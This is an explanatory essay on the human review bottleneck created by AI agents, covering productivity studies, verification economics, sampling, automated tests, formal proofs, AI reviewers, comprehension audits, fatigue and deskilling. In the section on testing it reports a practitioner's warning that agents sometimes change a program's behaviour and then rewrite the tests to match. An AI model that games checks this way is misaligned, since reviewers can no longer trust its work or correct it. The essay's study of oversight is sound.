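A team might spend 100 hours on a new feature: 60 writing the code, 20 reviewing it and 20 on everything else, such as deciding what to build. If AI reduces the writing time to zero, each feature takes 40 hours, so the team can produce at most 2.5 times as much. If review then takes twice as long, perhaps because nobody on the team wrote the code, each feature takes 60 hours and the team can produce at most 1.67 times as much. If review takes four times as long, each feature takes 100 hours again and the team has gained nothing.

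Even these figures assume that people who used to write can move to reviewing. If only two specialists can review the work and both are already fully busy, faster writing doesn't increase the amount that gets reviewed. If each review took them twice as long, they would review half as much.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Programmers' gains shrank in roughly this way. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a person types, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases, the finished versions that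 users can install, rose by only 30%.

The 180% and 30% figures are not fully comparable because only the first includes autonomous agents. Demirer and colleagues left agents out of the estimate for releases because agents cannot release software themselves. Without agents, commits still rose more than four times as much as releases. The table shows the separate effect of each other tool about six months after adoption.

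| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the effect of agents. The averages are also high because they weight every developer equally. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had been making fewer than one commit a week, but by 62% among the busiest quarter. Reviewers on busy teams will therefore probably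 see a smaller increase than the average.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so at 0.25 extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to deal with it. Under their formula, even an unlimited supply of work from one stage would raise the next stage's output by at most about 59% if human effort there stayed the same.

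That limit is a rough guide, because they fitted the formula to autocomplete alone and assumed that every stage works the same way. For interactive agents, it predicted much smaller increases in files, commits and pull requests than occurred, probably because agents also help with those stages. The shortage of human effort then moves to later stages. Autonomous agents increased developers' pull requests by 72% but their commits by only 34%, because these agents open pull requests themselves, and each one goes into somebody's review queue.

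A count of releases can also understate what a team has achieved. If a team releases a new version every month and doubles the number of improvements in each, the count shows no gain. The study does not separate review from testing, planning and other work before a release. It is good evidence that faster coding leads to a much smaller increase in releases, but weaker evidence that review is the main reason.

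App store data suggest that the extra output has so far been of limited value to users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps are worse or people don't have time to find them. They also warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, and their data do not cover most of the software companies write for their own use.

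In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and move resources to the later stages by retraining people or hiring new ones. This follows from Amdahl's law, as long as the people who move can judge the work. Someone who wrote routine code may need a lot of training before they can decide whether an agent's design is safe to release.

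### The incentive to leave work unchecked

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a theory of why organisations would use work that nobody has checked. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on people:

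cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

A programmer learns within moments that a program will not run, but an investor may wait years to learn that a decision was bad. Experience makes checking faster because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but experts also charge more. If one reviewer checks work twice as fast as another but charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

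An organisation automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person. It checks the result only if checking costs less than the most it is willing to spend on it. The danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect these tasks to become more common because the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of checking.

An organisation can profit from using AI-generated work unchecked even when doing so is harmful overall. Suppose a company saves $50 on each item by using an agent, and a reliable check costs $30. One item in 50 contains an error that causes $2,000 of damage, so the average damage is $40 per item. If the company had to pay for all of it, the check would be worth buying. If customers bear three-quarters of the damage, they lose an average of $30 per item and the company loses only $10, so the company makes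 $20 more per item by skipping the check.

The model also shows how quickly the harm can grow. Catalini and colleagues calculate the amount of unverified work that fails to do what people wanted as:

harmful work = total agent work × share not verified × degree to which agents depart from what people want

If agents produce 1,000 items, people verify 600 and the departure rate is 10%, the 400 unverified items include 40 harmful ones. If output rises to 10,000 and people still verify 600, the number of harmful items rises to 940. A tenfold increase in output therefore increases harm more than twentyfold. This calculation assumes that verified work does no harm, which is too optimistic because reviewers miss many errors.

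### Where the model could be wrong

Catalini and colleagues' conclusion that unverified work will keep growing follows largely from their assumptions. They let computing power grow without limit while human experience stays bounded, and they take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. They do not estimate the cost of automation or verification from data. Their model therefore shows what would happen if automation became cheaper faster than verification, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

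Verification could become cheaper too. Catalini and colleagues note that some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to find. They also expect verification costs to fall as tools make an agent's behaviour easier to follow and records become harder to alter unnoticed. If these improve quickly enough, the amount of work too expensive to verify could shrink.

The shortage also depends heavily on whether AI can check AI. In Catalini and colleagues' model, such checks become almost free as computing power grows, but the checker tends to miss the same errors as the agent that made them. They assume that this problem is large and do not measure it. It is a reasonable worry when both systems come from the same AI model, but if a different kind of checker caught most of the errors, much of the shortage would disappear.

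The formula for the cost of verification may also exaggerate the cost of checking work whose outcome takes a long time to appear. It multiplies an expert's wage by the time until the outcome is known, on the grounds that the expert remains responsible throughout. That makes sense for an investor who has to answer for a decision ten years later. But a lawyer who spends an hour on a ten-year lease and then moves on costs the client far less than the formula gives.

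Making companies pay for their errors would strengthen their incentive to verify, as in the example of the $30 check. Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, and expect successful companies to guarantee the results they sell. But a company pays only if someone discovers the damage and traces it to the agent's work. This is hardest when the damage takes years to appear, which is also when the model predicts the least checking.

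The same delay makes the theory difficult to test. If unverified work causes hidden damage, visible faults may not increase for some time. The share of reverts did not rise at the company He and colleagues studied, but that is only weak evidence against the theory.

### When the sender saves time and the receiver pays

Inside a company, the same employer pays the person who submits the work and the person who reviews it. In open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, the two are often strangers, and the maintainers who look after a project and decide which changes to accept may be volunteers. Writing a change used to take considerable effort, which limited how many arrived. If ten people now spend five minutes each asking an AI agent for a change, and each change takes half an hour to review, a maintainer needs five hours to review what the contributors submitted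 in a combined 50 minutes.

In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 78% of 239 practitioners said they had to review more pull requests after AI-written ones became common in their projects. About 58% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers recruited many participants through open-source projects and others through LinkedIn, so not all were maintainers. People who feel overloaded may also have been more willing to answer.

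Few respondents objected to changes just because AI wrote them. They were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, came with an explanation and evidence of testing, and had a contributor who would answer questions and maintain the code later. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls the lack of these things "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to make up for whatever the contributor left out. Even a correct change can have a lot of this debt if nobody has explained why the project needs it.

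Careful newcomers may also suffer when reviewers are overloaded. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and found that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' changes was 18% lower than they estimate it would otherwise have been. These contributors' submissions may have become worse, or maintainers may have become less willing to give strangers a chance. An earlier study by Pinto and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that casual contributors made up almost half of the contributors to popular projects but wrote less than 2% of the commits. A project could therefore turn them all away and lose little code at first, but it would also lose people who might have become regular contributors.

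Some projects now reject AI-generated contributions outright, though most projects with an AI policy do not. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Hora and Robbes found rules on AI in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks). About 78% of these policies allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required some human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

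Such rules return some of the work to the sender, but they are hard to enforce. A contributor can hide their use of AI, and an agent can write the explanation as easily as the code. Maintainers may learn more by asking the contributor a question and seeing whether they can answer it, although this also takes maintainers' time.

The same imbalance could affect anyone who has to read what strangers send, including journal editors, recruiters and officials who handle appeals. Some of them can turn work away, as an open-source project can. A journal can limit submissions, and an employer can close a vacancy after the first 200 applications. An office that must consider every appeal can't do this, so unless it gets more staff or finds a quicker way to check appeals, people will wait longer or their appeals will get less attention.

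## Which work should a person review, and what can stand in for the rest?

A person should review a piece of work when the loss that the review is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of the review. As a formula, review is worthwhile when:

probability of an error × detection rate × loss from the error > cost of review

Suppose 2% of an agent's contracts contain an error, a lawyer would catch 70% of those errors, and each one that gets through costs $10,000. Reviewing a contract then prevents an average loss of $140, which justifies a review that costs $100. If an error costs only $1,000, the review prevents an average loss of $14 and isn't worth $100. When a full review costs more than it saves, organisations can use sampling, automated tests, formal proofs and AI reviewers, each of which replaces part of a human review.

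### Applying the rule

By the same calculation, a second $100 review would cost more than it saved. After the first lawyer's review, 0.6% of the contracts still contain an error, and a second lawyer who caught 70% of those would prevent an average loss of $42. Review is also worth less when agents make fewer errors. If only 1% of contracts contain an error, even the first review prevents an average loss of just $70, and probably less, because people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

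The probability of an error is usually the hardest number to find. An insurer that has checked 10,000 routine letters knows roughly how often they go wrong, but it may have no such record for an agent that deletes customer files. If a wrong deletion costs $1 million, reviewing each deletion prevents an average loss of $70 when one in 10,000 is wrong and $700 when one in 1,000 is. A $100 review is worthwhile only at the higher error rate, and the insurer might need thousands of deletions to learn which rate is right.

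Irreversible harm is a second difficulty, because the rule relies on averages. A company can treat regular $1,000 mistakes as a running cost, but not a single loss that would bankrupt it, and savings elsewhere can't restore a patient's health. Irreversible work also needs review before it takes effect. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, so a supervisor might be able to approve only those. That would require a reliable way to identify them, and reversible actions can still do damage before anyone reverses them.

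Programmers who lack reliable probabilities often sort changes by their consequences. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) recommends considering what happens if the change breaks, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A change to a setting might get an automatic check and a glance, while a change to a payment system would get tests, two AI reviewers, a security check and a review by someone who owns that system. Many developers already work roughly this way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company and interviews with 24 others there. Of those asked how they divide their attention, 57% said they concentrate on selected parts of a change and 36% said they assess its risk first.

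Osmani also has agents sort incoming changes by risk, then closely reads the ones they flag as dangerous and spends a few minutes confirming the others. An agent that misunderstands a change can misjudge its risk, so someone needs to carefully review a few of the changes it rates as safe.

### What a sample can establish

If a reviewer checks 300 items chosen at random and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of drawing 300 items without an error would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. For other sample sizes with no errors, dividing three by the number of items checked gives the approximate upper limit. The last column of the table shows how likely each sample is to include an error that occurs once in 10,000 items.

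| Items checked, no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Chance of including a 1-in-10,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |

Finding no errors in a sample of 300 is almost no evidence about rare disasters. If an agent sends one patient's records to another patient in one of every 10,000 letters, the sample will probably contain no such letter, but 100,000 letters will contain about ten.

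The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors can rule out only error rates above about 1.4%. It makes sense to check sampled items more thoroughly than usual, because each one represents many that nobody will read.

A sample describes only the work it came from. If the company switches to a new model, rewrites the agent's instructions or gives it a new kind of case, last month's result may no longer apply. Small, regular samples can reveal a large change quickly. If an agent's error rate jumps to 10%, a reviewer who checks ten items a day and catches 70% of the errors in them has about an even chance of finding an error on the first day and a 97% chance within five days. With the same checks, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% could go unnoticed for months.

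Reviewers may also want to check items that look suspicious. Checking these items finds more errors but makes errors seem more common than they are, so reviewers should keep those results separate from the random sample.

### Testing a program nobody could read in time

Automated tests can check far more code than people can read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents took 11 days to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, which would take a person about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read at 400 lines an hour. The finished change added more than a million lines, which would take about twice as long. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

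He first spent about three hours with Claude developing a written guide to expressing Bun's Zig code in Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated the rest. Before the agents saved each piece of code, two other copies of Claude reviewed it, instructed to find reasons it would fail. These reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft took about two days, and the agents then spent about 12 hours fixing about 1,600 errors from the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. Finally, they worked through Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate checks.

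These methods caught different faults. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig's allows. In one case, the new code gave memory to another component to close later, but then released it too early. The code compiled and looked plausible, but an AI reviewer found the fault. Sumner read the guide and monitored the agents' output. When he found a problem, he usually changed the agents' process instead of correcting the code by hand.

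Bun was unusually well suited to this approach. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and the tests were written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on both versions. But passing the tests did not prove that the program had no faults. Sumner lists 13 crashes and memory problems that his team fixed in one earlier release, even though the team had been running the tests on every change. In July 2026, Willison (2026) found signs that Claude Code was already running the Rust version on users' computers. That suggests the new version worked well enough for everyday use, but it doesn't show how many faults remained.

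Most new software has no earlier version to compare with, so somebody has to decide what the tests should check. If an agent writes both the program and the tests, it can put the same misunderstanding into both. Osmani warns that agents sometimes change how a program behaves and then rewrite the test to match, so he recommends reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code. He also recommends mutation testing, which means deliberately adding small faults to a program to see whether the tests fail. For example, if a shop's program is altered to charge tax twice and every test still passes, the tests are not checking the tax.

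### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof covers every case its statement describes, while a test covers only the cases it tries. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Many came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before, and the check is equally strict however long the proof is.

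However, Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean version, and an expert who spent a week on each would need more than four years. Problems appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others. Lean would normally reject a step with a sign error.

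Even with a complete formal proof, a person has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. An AI system might prove that every object with properties A and B also has property C, when no object has both A and B. The proof would be valid but worthless. Someone also has to judge whether the result is new and important.

People also need to understand a proof to build on it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for an earlier release of ten results, and took responsibility for their correctness. Doing this thoroughly for 722 results would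 be far harder.

Few other kinds of work allow checks this strong. A hospital could automatically check that a letter names the right patient and gives a permitted dose, but not that it addresses the patient's concern. Automating the name and dose checks would still give the doctor more time to review how the letter addresses that concern.

### Can AI review AI?

AI reviewers are already common in software, and developers generally like them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of respondents had used AI for review. Among those asked about its effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. But 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

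People who used AI for review also reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than people who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. A survey at one point in time cannot show whether they would have struggled more without AI.

Records from GitHub look worse for AI reviewers. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied agent-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45.2% of those with only AI reviewers and 68.4% of those with only human reviewers. This gap does not show that AI review led to rejection, because maintainers may comment mainly on changes they want and ignore the rest.

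The researchers also examined 98 unmerged, closed pull requests that had only AI reviewers. In 60% of these, fewer than a third of the comments raised a substantial problem such as a crash or a security flaw. The researchers did not count such comments for merged pull requests, so they cannot tell whether noisy comments contributed to the rejections. They also did not measure what share of the real errors the AI tools found.

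Published detection rates vary too much to settle the question. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of blog posts and online discussions, includes one practitioner's account that the review tool CodeRabbit found about 82% of deliberately planted bugs. A benchmark that Osmani cites gives it a detection rate of 44%. Planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so a company should test a reviewer on errors from its own work before relying on it.

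Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. If they tend to miss the same errors, they may together miss nearly 30%.

Osmani expects models from the same family to share many blind spots, so he regards four copies of one model as effectively a single reviewer that costs more. He cites an engineer who ran four different AI tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places, and 93.4% of those were each flagged by only one tool. The tools may be good at finding different errors, but nobody had confirmed that all the flags were real errors, and tools that raised mostly false alarms at random would also rarely agree.

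A second copy of the same model can still be a useful reviewer. In the Bun project, one found bugs the first copy had written. A reviewer that does not see the author's reasoning is less likely to be misled by it. But if the model lacks information about how some component works, a fresh copy will lack it too.

An organisation can measure how often two reviewers miss the same errors by planting some. Suppose it plants 200 and each reviewer misses 60. If their misses are unrelated, they should both miss about 18 of the same errors. If they both miss the same 50, the second reviewer adds little. Running the same test on an AI reviewer and a human one would show whether the person catches enough of the errors the AI misses to justify the cost.

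### Review everything, review some things or forbid it

Software organisations disagree about how much human review to keep. Newman and colleagues report that OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, and Debian, which develops a free operating system, require people to review every change. Both cite security and the need for human responsibility. The software company StrongDM, by contrast, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Some people take a middle position and want human review only for selected concerns, such as design or security.

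If people review everything, nobody has to predict which changes are dangerous. This is reasonable when there is little work or when almost any mistake could be serious. But if the volume grows and the number of reviewers doesn't, each review gets shorter, and reviewers may end up just clicking "approve". Agarwal and colleagues also found practitioners reporting that requiring human approval for every change slows work down, while requiring it only for important changes can speed work up.

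A team that forbids review has to put its effort into instructions and automated checks, and can't rely on approvals that catch little. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents and completes around 40 pull requests a day. Chen has largely stopped reading the code, but he writes detailed plans first and runs an automated check before merging. Osmani considers this reasonable for someone without a large team or an old system to maintain, and dangerous for most others. Under an outright ban, a team also can't discover through occasional reading that its automated checks have stopped working.

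Reviewing only selected concerns fits the cost rule best, and many developers are starting to work this way. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This kind of review works better if someone else has already dealt with the routine faults. When respondents picked the two most helpful changes to the review process, they most often chose expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it.

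The drawback is that reviewers may gradually lose track of how the code works. The practitioners whose accounts Agarwal and colleagues analysed call this comprehension debt, and some believe it grows even when people review the overall design attentively. For instance, a team might approve a sensible plan for a billing system but be unable to find the fault when customers receive the wrong bills. These accounts record what people believe, and many come from enthusiasts or companies selling review tools. Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey were almost evenly split on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the code.

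Public projects may be moving back towards human review. In a separate analysis of GitHub data, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to near the 14% typical of human-written ones by early 2026. However, in 40% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that counts, and less if it doesn't.

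### Asking people to explain the work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes audits at companies that develop the most advanced AI, to test whether anyone responsible for a piece of work understands it. Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and call in the people responsible at short notice. These people would spend up to about 90 minutes explaining what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

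At least one person would need to give an adequate answer about each important aspect, but nobody would have to know everything or explain the inner workings of an AI model beyond what experts generally understand. The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team had filled the gap in its knowledge. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything. Individuals would face no punishment, so that they had less reason to bluff.

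A company would need relatively few audits because each one covers a whole contribution, which may include hundreds of pull requests. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Finding one failure shows that a problem exists, but 17 audits are too few to measure how common it is.

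No company has piloted the audits. People might cram beforehand, and auditors who depend on the company for income or access might hesitate to fail it. The paper proposes short notice and follow-up questions to address the first problem, and independent oversight to address the second. Understanding also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a researcher could explain an experiment clearly and still have chosen the wrong measurements. The audits would therefore need to accompany tests and review, but they could show whether anyone could step in if the work went wrong, which tests and review do not.

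### Haven't managers always answered for work they did not read?

The head of an accounting firm can reasonably sign off on thousands of tax returns without reading them, because the staff have a track record, have something to lose if they are careless, and tend to make different mistakes from one another. These reasons apply only partly to many copies of one AI model, so it may be reasonable to ask more of someone who supervises AI agents.

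A model can build a track record much faster than a person, since its copies may complete more tax returns in a week than an accountant does in a career. But the record may lose its value when the model's developer updates the model or the firm gives it a different kind of client. AI can also make the track records of human staff less useful. One software developer told Newman and colleagues that they used to check reliable coworkers' code less rigorously. Now that they can't tell how involved a coworker was, every change needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". A manager who trusts a careful accountant may be trusting an AI system whose work the accountant never checked.

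Liability carries over less well to AI models. Accountants know while they work that carelessness could lose them a bonus, a job or a professional licence, but an AI model has none of these to lose. The firm might recover money from the company that sold the model, which would give that company a reason to improve it. But nobody involved in preparing the return would have a personal reason to take care unless a member of staff was held responsible for it.

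When people make different mistakes, the firm is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose a new tax rule is confusing and each of 100 accountants has a 2% chance of misreading it. If they work independently, about two of them will get it wrong, and it is almost impossible that all of them will. If the work is done instead by 100 copies of one model that has the same 2% chance of misreading the rule and always interprets it the same way, the average number of mistakes is the same, but there is a 2% chance that the firm files every return incorrectly.

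The contrast is less sharp in practice, because accountants who attended the same bad training course may all make the same mistake, and a model can give different answers to the same question. A shared mistake can also be easier to deal with. If every copy misreads a common rule, checking a handful of returns will reveal it, and one new instruction may correct every copy. Shared mistakes about unusual cases, such as clients who moved abroad halfway through the year, are the most dangerous because a small sample may not include any of those cases.

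A manager can allow for these differences by treating each new version of a model like a new employee, reading most of its work at first and then moving to samples. Unlike an employee, a model should go through this again after every update. The manager should also deliberately include unusual cases, since every copy may get them wrong in the same way.

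## How does supervising AI affect people's fatigue and skills?

In one survey, people whose AI tools needed close supervision reported more mental fatigue than people whose tools needed little, but the survey cannot show that supervision caused the fatigue. It is less clear whether relying on AI weakens the skills people need to check its work. Polish doctors found fewer precancerous growths without AI after it became routine in their clinics, but Norwegian doctors who stopped using AI did about as well as before they started. The two problems need different remedies because rest relieves fatigue but does not restore a skill, which takes practice.

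### "Brain fry"

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. In January 2026, Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time employees of large US companies. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced brain fry, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). They described mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

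Oversight was the most tiring kind of AI use. People whose tools needed a lot of monitoring reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose tools needed little. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting a model's text as an example of high oversight, and letting an agent complete administrative tasks as an example of low oversight.

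The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that people felt most productive with three AI tools and less productive with four or more. This is close to the two to four agents that one person can probably direct on substantial work, but the survey counted tools, and one tool can run ten agents or none.

Workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds*. CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI Use* reports the same, although Axios says that such use can also reduce brain fry. The researchers use "burnout" to mean mainly emotional exhaustion. An accounts clerk who no longer types in invoices might dread work less and still go home with a headache from checking the AI agent's entries. Gabriella Kellerman,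 one of the researchers, told UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026) that employers who look only for burnout will miss this mental fatigue.

Each person answered the survey only once, so it cannot show whether oversight or fatigue came first. Oversight may tire people, or tired people may feel that their tools need more watching. A third factor could also cause both. For example, a manager in a short-staffed department probably has more AI output to check and more other work to do. Workers who felt that their organisation valued work-life balance had fatigue scores 28% lower, a bigger difference than the one associated with oversight. The direction of causation is unclear here too, because good employers may prevent fatigue or exhausted people may judge their employers more harshly.

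The question about brain fry adds to the difficulty because it was about fatigue that "results from" AI, so anyone who said yes had to work out what had tired them. It also covered any time they had ever felt this way, so one bad afternoon counted as much as months of exhaustion. People with brain fry scored 39% higher on major errors, but they were reporting their own errors, and someone who feels foggy may remember more of them. BCG also advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. A stronger study would randomly assign some employees to supervise fewer agents and compare their fatigue and actual mistakes with their colleagues'.

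### Where the saved time goes

The BCG survey found that people also reported more fatigue when AI had increased their workload. A field study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests how a time-saving tool can increase workload. From April to December 2025, they studied a US technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed work two days a week and interviewed about forty people, including engineers and designers.

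Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that employees took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during what used to be breaks, at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept more tasks going at once, reviewing code or sitting in a meeting while AI worked in the background, and some ran several agents. A designer who saves an hour on one mock-up might use it to start two more and to try some code that an engineer used to write. The designer then has four pieces of work to check and has to keep switching between them, which makes people slower and less accurate even in simple laboratory tasks.

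Employees often did more without being asked. They described the work as exciting, but looking back over a longer period, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye warns of a cycle in which managers come to expect the extra output, which pushes people to take on still more.

Eight months of observation can show better than a single questionnaire how a pattern like this develops. But the researchers studied one company without a comparison group, so they cannot tell how much of the extra work was due to AI rather than other causes, such as a busy year. Rogelberg writes that the added workload led to burnout and made work less efficient in the long run. Ye says, more cautiously, that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgement and increase errors.

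If Ye and Ranganathan are right, faster agents will not make supervisors less tired, because people will fill the time they save with more work. Ye recommends handling non-urgent AI output in batches, protecting time to concentrate, and pausing before a major decision to look for a counterargument. These habits would be hard to keep at a company that rewards people for how much they produce.

### Bainbridge's irony

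People who supervise automation can gradually lose the skills they need to step in when it fails, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). People keep a skill by using it, and the more reliable the machine, the less practice its supervisor gets. The cases that still need a person also tend to be the difficult ones. For example, a pilot who flies by hand only when the autopilot can't handle the conditions may have to fly in a storm without having practiced that year.

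Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant can rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand. Their successors never had that experience. A company could therefore automate a job and see no decline in the quality of supervision until the original staff retire years later.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

Researchers have used colonoscopies to test directly whether people get worse at a task after doing it with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it in some colonoscopies, chosen at random, The Hospitalist reports. Researchers compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after the centres introduced the system. The share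 in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis.

That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000, but lost skill may not be the reason. The later patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after its introduction. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if doctors were just as skilled. Detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. The same pattern would appear if some of those centres had started with unusually high rates by chance and then returned to normal. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned in Science Media Centre Spain's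 *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 mm or more.

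| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterward, but two of the seven, who had above-average rates from the start, did just over half of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the group's results were almost the same as before AI.

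The Norwegian trial was large enough to make a loss as big as the Polish one unlikely, though a smaller loss is still possible. The Polish decline works out as a 27% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds for experienced doctors, and from a 21% fall to a 34% rise for the others. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, and in an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, AI's benefit came mainly from small adenomas. If doctors had become worse at spotting only the smallest growths, the Norwegian trial would not have detected it.

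Each Norwegian doctor did between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with AI, which may be too few to cause a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss. Together, the studies make a large, rapid loss of skill look unlikely, but they provide little evidence about what happens after years of use. The risk from agents may also be greater than these studies suggest, because a doctor with AI still handles the camera and looks at every image, while a programmer who gives an agent a whole feature to build may practise almost none of the work.

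### Programmers who write less code

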